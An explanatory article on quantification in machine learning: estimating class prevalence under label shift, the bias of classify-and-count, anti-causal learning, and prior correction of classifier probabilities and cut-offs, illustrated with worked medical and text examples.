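# Quantification under dataset shift: estimating class prevalence when labels cause features

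## How does estimating class proportions differ from classifying?

Quantification estimates what share of an unlabelled dataset belongs to each class, such as the fraction of a month's patients who have a certain disease or the fraction of posts about a politician that are favourable. Classification, the more familiar task, decides the class of each item. Both are forms of supervised learning, so both learn how an item's observable features relate to its class from training data, a collection of items with known classes. A classifier then returns a label for each new item, while a quantifier takes a whole batch and returns class proportions that add up to 1.

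The textbook *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two survey questions. A telecoms company asks its customers how satisfied they are so that it can find those who may leave and call them with a better offer. A market researcher asks people what they think of onions in cheeseburgers, and wants to know only how many like them, not whether a particular respondent does.

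Several disciplines work almost entirely on estimating class proportions. Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is in a region or an age group. Where no doctor has certified a death, they may use a verbal autopsy, in which relatives describe the symptoms that came before it, to estimate the distribution of causes over the whole population. Ecologists photograph seawater or the seabed to estimate the share of each species. González, Castaño and colleagues (2016), in *A Review on Quantification Learning*, name opinion research on social media as perhaps the most popular application. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, named the task quantification and gave examples such as tracking the number of news articles about terrorism each month. Practitioners were already correcting counts for classification errors by the 1960s.

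In nearly all these uses, the new data have a different mix of classes from the training data. Researchers train verbal autopsy models on hospital deaths and apply them in places far from any hospital. Esuli and colleagues describe a coral reef project whose training images came mostly from the Bahamas and Caicos, while the images to analyse came from several other places, including the coasts of Mexico and Venezuela. Sometimes analysts create the mismatch deliberately. A random training sample for a one-in-a-million disease would contain almost no cases, so they include every case they can find.

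### Notation, and the kinds of shift

Each item has features X and a label Y, which is 1 for positive items and 0 for negative ones. The labelled training data come from a source distribution P and the unlabelled data from a target distribution Q. The prevalence of the positive class, meaning its share of the population, is p = P(Y = 1) in the source and q = Q(Y = 1) in the target. A quantifier computes an estimate q̂ of q without using any target labels.

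The usual measure of error in quantification is the absolute difference between the estimated and true prevalence, |q̂ − q|, averaged over the classes when there are more than two. It treats an error of one percentage point the same whether the class is rare or common. This suits an airline that overbooks flights, which loses the same number of seats if it predicts 5% no-shows when the truth is 10% as if it predicts 15% when the truth is 20%. It suits estimates of causes of death less well, because estimating 1.01% when the truth is 0.01% is a far worse mistake than estimating 11% when the truth is 10%.

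Most classifiers compute a score s(x) for an item with features x and label the item positive if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate, tpr, is the share of truly positive items that the classifier labels positive, known in medicine as the sensitivity of a test. The false positive rate, fpr, is the share of truly negative items that it labels positive, and 1 − fpr is the specificity.

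Some scores are meant as probabilities, and then it matters whether they are calibrated. A score is calibrated if, among the items that receive the score s, a share s really is positive:

P(Y = 1 ∣ s(X) = s) = s

If only 10% of the items with a score of 0.5 are positive, the score is too high. Calibration is relative to one population. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples with different prevalences.

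Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of features and labels. Each joint distribution can be written as P(Y)P(X ∣ Y) or as P(X)P(Y ∣ X), and researchers sort shifts by which of these four factors change.

| | Features, P(X) | Prevalence, P(Y) | Features within each class, P(X ∣ Y) | Label given features, P(Y ∣ X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
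| Covariate shift | changes | may change | changes | same |
| Concept shift | same | may change | changes | changes |

Label shift, also known as prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in how common each class is, while the features within each class stay the same. In flu season, for example, more people have flu, but flu looks the same as before. Label shift is naturally expected when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of features, while an item with given features is as likely to be positive as before. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the example of an opinion study whose training data come from a different part of the population than its test data. Concept shift is a change in what the class means. If doctors raise the blood reading above which they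 diagnose a condition, its prevalence falls although nobody's blood has changed.

The types of shift in the table can overlap. If the features separate two classes perfectly, a change in prevalence leaves both P(X ∣ Y) and P(Y ∣ X) unchanged, so it meets the basic definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. González, Moreo and Sebastiani remove this overlap by requiring P(X ∣ Y) to change under covariate shift, and the table follows them. They also assume that P(X) stays fixed under concept shift, but acknowledge that it may change in practice, for example when a virus mutates and produces new symptoms. In that case all four distributions change, leaving nothing stable to learn from the source data.

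Most of what researchers know about quantification methods concerns label shift, the first row. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers often consider label shift the "paradigmatic case" of dataset shift, and that the quantification literature has paid considerably less attention to the other two kinds.

### When the training prevalence is already the answer

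Without shift, estimating prevalence does not require a classifier. If P and Q are the same distribution, then q = p, so the share of positives among the training labels is an estimate of q. With 1,000 training items drawn at random and a prevalence of 50%, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.6 percentage points.

Researchers use this constant answer as a trivial baseline called maximum likelihood prevalence estimation. Esuli and colleagues doubt that it should be used even as a baseline. No real method can beat it on data without shift, but that doesn't mean the real methods are bad. Esuli and colleagues imagine a client who orders a system to monitor customer comments and receives one that always returns the same percentage. The client would be dissatisfied even if the system had beaten every rival in testing.

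Another option is to draw a random sample from the target and have people label it. Forman calculated that about 100 items are enough to estimate a prevalence of 40% to within 10 percentage points, but that estimating a prevalence of 4% to within one point takes about 1,500. For a single estimate, labelling may well be less work than building a model, but it becomes a lot of work when someone needs a new estimate every day or estimates for hundreds of classes.

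### Classify and count

The obvious way to quantify is to run a classifier over the target data and report the share of items it labels as positive. This method, called classify and count, is exact if the classifier is perfect. Real classifiers produce false positives (negative items labeled as positive) and false negatives (positive items labeled as negative), and the count is correct only if there are equally many of each, so that they cancel.

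The usual measures of classification do not measure whether false positives and false negatives balance. Esuli and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same test set, one with 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, the other with 8 false positives and 10 false negatives. The second has a higher F1 score, a standard measure that penalises the sum of the two kinds of error, even though the first counts the positives exactly and the second is two short. The imbalance can be much larger in practice. Their book cites an experiment on 5,148 test sets in which a standard text classifier made about nine false positives for every false negative on the majority class.

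When prevalence changes, a classifier's estimate of it can become wrong even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate (tpr) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (fpr) of 0.1, and was trained on data with p = 0.5. If 500 of 1,000 new items are positive, it labels 450 of them positive, along with 50 of the 500 negatives, so the estimated prevalence is 50%, which is correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 are positive, it labels 90 of them positive, along with 90 of the 900 negatives. The estimate is then 18% instead of 10%, although accuracy is 90% in both cases.

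A much worse classifier can estimate the proportion of positives just as well at one particular prevalence. A classifier with a tpr of 0.6 and an fpr of 0.4 is correct on only 60% of items, but when half the items are positive, it labels exactly 50% of all items positive.

| True prevalence | Reported with tpr 0.9, fpr 0.1 (accuracy 90%) | Reported with tpr 0.6, fpr 0.4 (accuracy 60%) |
|---|---|---|
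| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 42% |

Under label shift both rates carry over from source to target, because each depends only on what the items of one class look like. The reported share is therefore a straight line in q:

reported share = tpr · q + fpr · (1 − q)

Subtracting q gives the error, fpr · (1 − q) − (1 − tpr) · q, which is the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. It is zero at a single prevalence:

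q₀ = fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr)

The method overestimates prevalence below q₀ and underestimates it above q₀, with an error proportional to the distance from q₀. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, compares this to a broken clock, which is also right at one moment of the day.

Tasche also shows that the error can never exceed the larger of fpr and 1 − tpr, which is 10 percentage points in the running example. An error that large is tolerable for a common class but not for a rare one. When the true prevalence is 1%, the classifier's estimate is 10.8%.

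As a rule of thumb, classify and count is biased towards the training prevalence. Esuli and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of 5,000 film reviews, with between 10% and 90% positive reviews, and applied each to test samples ranging from 0% to 100% positive. The estimates always fell between the true prevalence and the training prevalence, and were very often much closer to the training prevalence.

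Strictly, the estimate is pulled towards q₀, which need not equal the training prevalence p. In one of Tasche's examples, a single feature follows a bell curve in each class, with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, and the training prevalence is 25%. A threshold halfway between the means minimises the worst-case error, and both error rates are about 16%. Equal error rates put q₀ at 50%, so this classifier would label about 33% of its own training population positive. Forman found the same mismatch in text data. With 20% positives in the test set, classify and count did best when the training set had around 30%.

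In practice, the size of the error depends heavily on the training set. In 2023 experiments, González and colleagues trained on 5,000 Amazon reviews at a time and tested on samples of 500, varying the prevalence in both. When the two prevalences matched, classify and count had a mean absolute error of 0.035, whereas repeating the training prevalence would have been off by 0.02 at most. When they differed by 0.5, the error was about 0.17. It reached 0.74 at the extremes, where a class that made up 2% of the training set made up all of the test sample. Since every item in such a sample belongs to that class, the classifier got nearly three-quarters of them wrong. It had learned from so few examples of the class that it hardly ever predicted it. The error therefore has two sources: the prevalence moves away from q₀, and a lopsided training set produces lopsided error rates.

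More training data did not make classify and count accurate in Forman's experiments on 21 text classification tasks, because each classifier remained tuned to a particular percentage of positives. He also rejected two other fixes. The first moves the threshold during training until false positives and false negatives balance, but they balance at only one prevalence, which may differ from the target's. The second, now known as probabilistic count, adds up predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. It fails for a similar reason, since probabilities calibrated at the training prevalence lose their calibration when the prevalence changes. The straight line is more useful, because anyone who knows tpr and fpr can solve it for q.

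## What does it mean for labels to cause features?

Solving the linear equation for q works only if tpr and fpr are the same in the target as in the source, which is true under label shift. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the case for expecting label shift depends on whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. Later work on label shift builds on this argument.

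In causal learning, a model predicts an effect from its cause, such as lung disease from smoking habits. In anti-causal learning, which is very common, a model predicts a cause from its effects, such as flu from a cough. Digit classification is anti-causal because a person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which produces an image, and the classifier has to infer the intention from the image. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats sentiment classification the same way, since a reviewer's opinion produces the words of the review.

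### The mechanism and its input

The joint distribution of features X and labels Y can be written as P(Y) P(X ∣ Y) or P(X) P(Y ∣ X). If Y causes X, only the first product follows the order in which the data were generated. P(Y) is the distribution of the cause, and P(X ∣ Y) is the mechanism by which it produces the effect.

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism is independent of its input, meaning that the mechanism contains no information about the distribution of the cause, and vice versa. If one changes, there is no reason to believe that the other does too. A post office that takes over a district with many 7s in its postcodes will see more 7s, but people will write them as before. Another of their examples is splicing, the process by which cells cut and rejoin gene transcripts. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism may be the same in all of them.

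This is different from statistical independence. Intentions and images depend on each other very strongly, or nobody could read handwriting. The independence holds between two distributions, and one way to define it uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. For a cause C and an effect E, the principle requires, up to a constant, that

K(P(C, E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E ∣ C))

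so that describing the two factors together saves nothing over describing them separately. In the opposite order, P(E) and P(C ∣ E) generally overlap, because both derive from the same P(C) and P(E ∣ C).

Nobody can compute K exactly. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) approximated it by measuring how far neural networks could compress six collections of translated text whose original language was known. In five of the six, describing the original and then the translation took fewer bits than the reverse.

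### From causal direction to the kind of shift

Suppose that Y causes X and that the prevalence changes from p to q. The input to the mechanism has changed, which gives no reason to think that the mechanism has. So Q(X ∣ Y) = P(X ∣ Y), which is the definition of label shift. The features follow a mixture of the two class distributions, now in new proportions:

Q(X) = q · P(X ∣ Y = 1) + (1 − q) · P(X ∣ Y = 0)

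Unless the classes look identical, Q(X) therefore differs from P(X). By Bayes' rule the posterior, the probability of a class given the features, changes as well:

Q(Y = 1 ∣ X) = q · P(X ∣ Y = 1) / Q(X)

Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough, and 20% of people without flu have one. If the prevalence of flu rises from 10% to 50%, the share of people who have a cough rises from 26% to 50%. The probability that someone with a cough has flu rises from 31% to 80%.

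Now suppose X causes Y. A disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, and smokers make up 40% of the source population but only 10% of the target. The mechanism is now P(Y ∣ X), so the two risks stay the same and the result is covariate shift. Prevalence changes too, from 11% to 6.5%. P(X ∣ Y) also changes, since the share of smokers among the ill drops from 73% to 31%.

The two cases need different estimators. For the smokers, averaging the old risks over the new population gives the correct prevalence, 6.5%. The same calculation for flu gives 17% when the true prevalence is 50%, because the posteriors are out of date. In the smoking case, treating smoking as a symptom and solving the straight-line equation with the old shares of smokers among the ill and the healthy gives an impossible prevalence of −71%.

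But knowing that Y causes X does not guarantee label shift. The principle gives no reason to expect P(Y) and P(X ∣ Y) to change together, but it does not rule this out. Schölkopf and colleagues consider a case where, as in quantification, someone has labelled source data but only features from the target. Their first step is to decide whether P(Y) or P(X ∣ Y) has changed. They offer only rough ideas for doing this, and these need further assumptions, for example about the form of the noise.

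Anti-causal problems in which P(X ∣ Y) changes are easy to find. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, mention vision systems that may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The cow still causes its image, but the distribution of cow images differs from the one in training. P(X ∣ Y) can also change because the label is too coarse. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, point out that the real cause of a handwritten digit is a state of the writer's brain, and that "7" covers many such states. If the new writers put a dash through their sevens, P(X ∣ Y) changes even though brain states produce handwriting in the same way as before.

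The principle can also fail. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) notes that results about learning from causes depend on it. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) say it may fail if mechanisms have evolved together or if a hidden third variable influences both the cause and the mechanism. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who knows the class and adjusts the questions to the students.

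Researchers can't always determine the causal direction from the data, either. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, point out that if two variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" fit the data equally well. Researchers usually have to rely on knowledge of the subject to decide the direction, and for some tasks they disagree about it.

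### Recovering the causes from their effects

If label shift holds, the only unknown is the new prevalence. The distribution of target features determines it if the mechanism P(X ∣ Y) always turns different class distributions into different feature distributions. Schölkopf and colleagues call such a mechanism injective.

When the features take finitely many values, this is a condition on a matrix M with one column per class and one row per feature value. Each entry is the probability of that feature value in that class. Under label shift,

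Q(X) = M · Q(Y)

The source data supply M, and the unlabelled target data supply Q(X). The equation has a single solution for Q(Y) exactly when M has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. There must therefore be at least as many feature values as classes. (Schölkopf and colleagues write this as |X| ≤ |Y|, which looks like the reverse, but in that passage X stands for the cause and Y for the effect.)

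In the flu example, the columns of M are (0.8, 0.2) for people with flu and (0.2, 0.8) for people without it, where each column gives the shares with and without a cough. If half of the target population coughs, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5, so we can calculate that q is 50% without diagnosing anyone in that population.

The method fails with three diseases and one yes-or-no symptom. Suppose that disease A causes fever in 90% of patients, B in 50% and C in 10%. If half of the patients have a fever, they may all have B, or half may have A and half C. Data from more patients would not settle which, but if B also gave most patients a rash and A and C never did, we could work out the share of each disease.

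*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) states the condition in a form that also covers continuous features, where the feature distributions of the classes must be linearly independent. The condition also applies to any summary of the features, and estimators based on a confusion matrix apply it to a classifier's output. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) adds that every class in the target must also occur in the source, since otherwise its column of M is unknown.

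A prevalence can be identifiable but still hard to estimate. If 51% of ill people and 49% of healthy people have a headache, the columns differ, so the condition holds. But an error of one percentage point in the share of people with headaches moves the estimated prevalence by 50 points.

### Evidence from unlabelled data

Schölkopf and colleagues tested what the principle implies for semi-supervised learning, not its implication that P(X ∣ Y) stays the same when prevalence changes. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution. The unlabelled items improve the estimate of P(X), but the model needs to estimate P(Y ∣ X). If X causes Y, P(X) describes the input and P(Y ∣ X) describes the mechanism, so knowing more about P(X) should not help the model estimate P(Y ∣ X). If Y causes X, both P(X) and P(Y ∣ X) derive from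 P(Y) and P(X ∣ Y), so P(X) may be informative about P(Y ∣ X). For instance, images of 1s and 7s may form two clusters, with the boundary between the classes in the gap.

They sorted published results by causal direction rather than running new experiments. The clearest results came from 31 regression datasets, in which the label is a number. They judged seven of these anti-causal and nine causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anti-causal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest two-sided p-value their test can produce with seven datasets), but did not reduce it significantly in the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

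They also looked at self-training, in which a classifier adds its own predictions to its training data, on 26 classification datasets. Self-training helped on several of the anti-causal datasets but made no significant difference on the three causal ones. Only one of a further eight benchmarks was causal.

The sorting is the weak point, and Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective. A dataset could count as anti-causal because of one feature that was an effect of the class or shared a hidden cause with it, and it counted as causal if they believed the dependence between the features and the class was mainly due to the features causing the class. They did sort the regression datasets before analysing them, which reduces the risk of bias. Still, a non-significant result in nine datasets does not show that the gain is zero.

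The results support the idea that unlabelled inputs are informative in anti-causal problems, and quantification relies on the same idea. They are not evidence that label shift holds in any particular application, because semi-supervised learning involves no shift.

Jin, Schölkopf and colleagues later tested the prediction on published results in language processing. Unlabelled data improved scores by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases, such as summarisation, and 1.70 points in 50 anti-causal ones, such as review sentiment (p = 0.011). They acknowledge that selection bias and differences in research effort between tasks may have inflated the gap.

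They also compared methods that adapt a model to a new domain using a small labelled sample, which comes closer to a test under shift. By the principle, these methods should help more in causal tasks, where P(Y ∣ X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anti-causal ones (p = 0.023). This difference fits the prediction, but the comparison does not separate label shift from other changes.

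In an experiment of their own, Jin and colleagues encrypted English text by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to whichever version served as the effect. Extra training on unlabelled text raised BLEU, a translation score out of 100, by 2 to 4 points when the model predicted the effect and by 38 points when it predicted the cause. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the extra training consisted of removing noise, which the model also had to do to predict the clean cause from a noisy effect.

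Wu and colleagues proved a version of the prediction for models whose parametric form is known in advance. They measured excess risk, the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, with m labelled source items and n unlabelled target items. In causal learning, if P(Y ∣ X) stays the same, excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the unlabelled items do not reduce it. In anti-causal learning, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

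In the most recent test, *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) simulated data from seven causal structures. On the purely causal data, standard semi-supervised methods gained almost nothing, as predicted, but the team's own method gained somewhat. Such a gain need not contradict the principle. As von Kügelgen and colleagues explain, P(X) shows which items are common, so a model that is too simple to be right everywhere can be right where most items lie. That lowers the average error even if P(X) contains no information about P(Y ∣ X).

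### When some features are causes and others effects

Risk factors such as age and smoking may cause a disease, and the disease causes symptoms and affects test results. Doctors use both kinds of feature to predict the disease. In *Semi-Generative Modelling*, von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019) analysed the simplest case, in which cause features X_C influence the label Y, which in turn influences effect features X_E. The joint distribution is then the product of P(X_C), P(Y ∣ X_C) and P(X_E ∣ Y).

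Suppose that only P(X_C) changes, as in the population with fewer smokers, where prevalence fell from 11% to 6.5%. The distribution of symptoms among ill people and among healthy people stays the same, so the symptoms alone show label shift. All the features together show covariate shift, because the probability of disease given both kinds of feature is proportional to P(Y ∣ X_C) P(X_E ∣ Y), and neither factor has changed. Someone with a given smoking status and set of symptoms is as likely to be ill as before. An estimator that assumes label shift can therefore use the symptoms but must leave out smoking.

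Even the symptoms become unreliable if a risk factor affects them directly. Suppose 40% of healthy smokers cough, but only 10% of healthy non-smokers do. As smokers become rarer, the share of healthy people who cough falls from 21% to 13%, so P(X_E ∣ Y) changes and the label shift assumption no longer holds. Any comparison must then be between people with the same smoking status, because within each group the symptoms are as common among the ill and among the healthy as they were before.

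von Kügelgen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for semi-supervised learning. When risk factors may affect symptoms, the useful information in unlabelled data lies in P(X_E ∣ X_C), the distribution of symptoms among people with the same risk factors. They built a method that looks for the classes there, and it was the only one they tested that beat ordinary supervised logistic regression on all five of their datasets. With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled heart patients, it raised accuracy from 53% to 72%, although a standard method that ignores causal roles reached 75%. Swapping the causes and effects made their methods worse.

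Moore and colleagues found larger gains in simulated data where some features were causes of the label and others were effects. With 40 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled items, their best method added 16 percentage points to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the labelled items alone, while labelling all 10,000 would have added 22 points.

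## What goes wrong in a classifier when prevalence changes?

The probability that a classifier gives an item depends on how well the item's features fit each class and on how common each class was in the training data. Under label shift, the fit stays the same but the class proportions are out of date. Anyone who knows the new prevalence q can replace the old one using Bayes' rule, without retraining the classifier or labelling new data. (Estimating q is a separate problem.)

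### Correcting the probabilities

In the source population, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an item with features x is positive:

P(Y = 1 ∣ x) / P(Y = 0 ∣ x) = [P(x ∣ Y = 1) / P(x ∣ Y = 0)] × [p / (1 − p)]

The first bracket compares how common the features are in the two classes, which label shift leaves unchanged. The target odds therefore have the same first bracket, with q in place of p in the second. Dividing one equation by the other gives the correction:

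new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula for probabilities. He noted that the formula relaxes one of the most basic assumptions in machine learning, that training and test data come from the same population.

The correction multiplies every item's odds by the same factor. In the running example, where prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the factor is 1/9:

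| Old probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 |

The formula also works for the labels alone. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out that if the distribution of features within each class stays the same, so does the within-class distribution of anything computed from them, including a classifier's scores and labels. With a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.1, an item labelled positive had a 90% chance of being positive at the old prevalence. Its odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the chance is now 50%. This matches the earlier count, in which 90 of the 180 items labelled positive were positive.

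For more than two classes, each old posterior is multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence to the old, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

Q(Y = y ∣ x) = [q(y) / p(y)] · P(Y = y ∣ x) / Σₖ [q(k) / p(k)] · P(Y = k ∣ x)

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already described this formula as well known. They motivate it with a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A model trained on such data has a built-in prevalence of 50%, however rare the disease is in the population.

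If the classifier's probabilities were not calibrated in the source population, the corrected probabilities will generally not be calibrated in the target population. The correction also leaves a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged, so it cannot fix a prediction that was certain and wrong.

### Moving the cut-off

If both kinds of error are equally bad, it is best to label an item positive when its probability of being positive is above 0.5. In the running example, a corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to an old score of 0.9, so the cut-off on the old score has to move from 0.5 to 0.9.

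If the cut-off stays the same, the classifier is no more accurate than a rule that labels everything negative. On 1,000 items, the classifier makes 90 false positives and 10 false negatives, while the rule misses all 100 positives, so each makes 100 errors. A higher cut-off can reduce the classifier's errors if the scores separate the stronger positive cases from the weaker ones.

Saerens and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with artificial data. They trained a neural network on 500 items from each of two classes, tested it on sets of 1,000 items with different prevalences, and repeated this ten times. The third column shows the network's accuracy after they corrected its outputs with the true prevalence.

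| True prevalence | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Accuracy of always choosing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 90% |
| 30% | 88.6% | 90.0% | 70% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 50% |
| 70% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 70% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 90% |

At a prevalence of 10%, the uncorrected network barely beat the trivial rule, and at 90% it did worse than the rule. Correction made little difference near the training prevalence.

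When the two errors have different costs, the cut-off depends on those costs. Elkan derived the best cut-off for any set of costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

c = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Suppose that missing an ill person is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy one. Then c is 0.05, and doctors should treat anyone whose probability of illness is above 5%. At a prevalence of 50%, even people the classifier labels negative have a 10% chance of being ill, so doctors should treat everyone. When prevalence falls to 10%, that chance falls to 1.2%, and doctors should treat only the people labelled positive. Per 1,000 people, this policy results in 90 unnecessary treatments and 10 missed cases. Since each missed case counts 19 times, the total harm equals that of 280 unnecessary treatments. Doctors who still relied on the old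 probabilities would treat everyone, including 900 healthy people.

A fall in prevalence can also make a classifier's positive labels too unreliable to act on. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, c is 0.8, so the positive labels justified action when 90% of them were correct but don't when only 50% are.

Companies also use cut-offs to decide which cases a person should check. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that sends a customer's message to a human if its model is less than 90% confident of the message's type. After a service outage, the share of complaints rises from one in ten to four in ten. If we treat this as a choice between complaints and other messages, the odds of a complaint rise by a factor of 6. A message that the model labels "not a complaint" with 90% confidence now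 has only a 60% chance of not being one, but the bank still processes it automatically. A message that the model labels "complaint" with 90% confidence now has a 98% chance of being one.

A classifier can support good decisions without being well calibrated everywhere. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, show that for a single decision it is enough that the true probability is above c for scores above the cut-off and below c for scores below it. If the prevalence is uncertain, the scores need to be calibrated over the range in which the cut-off might lie. In the running example with equal costs, the cut-off on the old score is 1 − q, so if q may be anywhere from 10% to 30%, only scores between 0.7 and 0.9 need to be calibrated.

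### What changes and what stays the same

| Changes with prevalence | Unaffected by label shift |
|---|---|
| Calibration | True and false positive rates at a fixed cut-off |
| Precision, the share of positive labels that are correct | ROC curve and the area under it |
| Best cut-off | Balanced accuracy at a fixed cut-off |
| Accuracy, in general | Ranking of items, with two classes |

The measures on the right depend only on how the classifier performs within each class. The ROC curve, for example, plots tpr against fpr for every cut-off, and balanced accuracy is the average of tpr and 1 − fpr. The measures on the left combine the classes in proportion to their prevalence.

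Precision can change dramatically:

precision = q · tpr / [q · tpr + (1 − q) · fpr]

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured how precision changes with prevalence, using a detector that reports an economic announcement whenever the price of stock market futures moves sharply. They ran it on three sets of dates and compared the results with official calendars. Every Federal Reserve meeting date had a real announcement, so precision was 100%. Of the first Fridays of the month, 82% had one, and precision was 91%. Of a wider range of business days, only 10.5% had one, and precision was 18.3%, far below the 95.5% expected from averaging the first two results.

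The formula predicted 17.7% for the third set. This test slightly favors the formula, because Huang and colleagues used the true positive rate measured on those same dates, which requires labels. Their counts show that this rate was 90% for Federal Reserve announcements but only about 66% in the third set, so more than prevalence changed. Even with the 90% rate, the formula would have predicted about 23%, much closer to the truth than 95.5%.

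At prevalence q, accuracy is q · tpr + (1 − q) · (1 − fpr). Accuracy stays at 90% in the running example only because the classifier recognises positives and negatives equally well. With a tpr of 0.95 and an fpr of 0.20, accuracy is 93.5% at a prevalence of 90% and 81.5% at a prevalence of 10%. For this reason, Flores and colleagues warn against directly comparing accuracy on samples with different prevalences.

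Comparing two models on the same sample can also mislead if both use an outdated cut-off. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a diabetes dataset in which prevalence rose from 21% in training to 50% in testing, and the features also changed. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a model that used prior knowledge from a language model had a higher F1 score than the baseline. The advantage disappeared when the baseline could use a different cut-off.

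Some tasks do not require an estimate of the new prevalence. With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the items, because it multiplies all their odds by the same factor. A hospital that can examine 100 patients can still choose the 100 with the highest scores, although it cannot tell from the old probabilities how many of them are ill. A laboratory that must hold false positives below 5% of healthy people can also keep its cut-off.

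With more than two classes, a change in prevalence can change which of two cases is more likely to belong to a given class. Suppose flu, colds and allergies were equally common in training. One patient has a 50% chance of flu and a 50% chance of a cold, and another has a 45% chance of flu and a 55% chance of an allergy. If flu still makes up a third of cases but colds rise to half and allergies fall to a sixth, the first patient's chance of flu falls to 40% and the second's rises to 62%. The second patient is now more likely to have flu than the first.

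Saerens and colleagues mention another way to avoid estimating prevalence, the min-max rule, which minimises the expected loss at the least favourable prevalence. When both kinds of error are equally serious, this usually means choosing the cut-off at which the two error rates are equal, so that accuracy is the same at every prevalence. The classifier in the running example already has equal error rates, so its accuracy stays at 90% under label shift. But when only 10% of items are positive, labelling everything negative is just as accurate.

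The area under the ROC curve is a convenient way to compare how well models rank items, but it does not measure whether their probabilities are right. Flores and colleagues explain that it measures how an ideally calibrated version of the score would perform. It can therefore stay the same while decisions based on the actual scores get worse.

### Measurements on medical images

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau and colleagues (2023) pointed out that medical image analysis research concentrates on new training methods and network architectures and pays little attention to changes in prevalence. In a follow-up, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), they tested the effects of these changes on 30 medical classification tasks and found that ignoring them could severely damage calibration, the choice of cut-off and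 estimates of classifier performance.

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides a neural network's raw outputs by a single number. This makes the network more or less confident overall, but it cannot correct for label shift, which requires a separate adjustment for each class.

Godau and colleagues also found that they could estimate the new prevalence accurately and reliably from the data. They proposed using the estimate to adjust a trained classifier to its new setting without new labels. Their experiments suggest that this could lead to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice.

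A classifier's existing calibration error can be a bigger problem than a change in prevalence. Iqbal and colleagues tested several models on five text datasets, resampled to simulate label shift, and found this was true of the models designed to choose between options without task-specific training. One commercial model, Jev, had an average calibration error of 28 percentage points on hate speech before any shift.

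### Calibration, quantification and accuracy prediction

Someone who applies a classifier to unlabelled data may want to know each item's probability of being positive, the share of positives, or the classifier's accuracy. Moreo proved that, with two classes, a perfect method for any one of these tasks can solve the other two. Perfect here means giving the right answer for any set of target items, including subsets chosen by their scores.

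The average of perfectly calibrated probabilities is the prevalence. If ten items each have a 30% chance of being positive, on average three are positive. To find the classifier's accuracy, Moreo separates the items the classifier labels positive from those it labels negative and calibrates each group. Summing the probabilities in the first group gives the number of correct positive labels, and summing one minus each probability in the second gives the number of correct negative labels.

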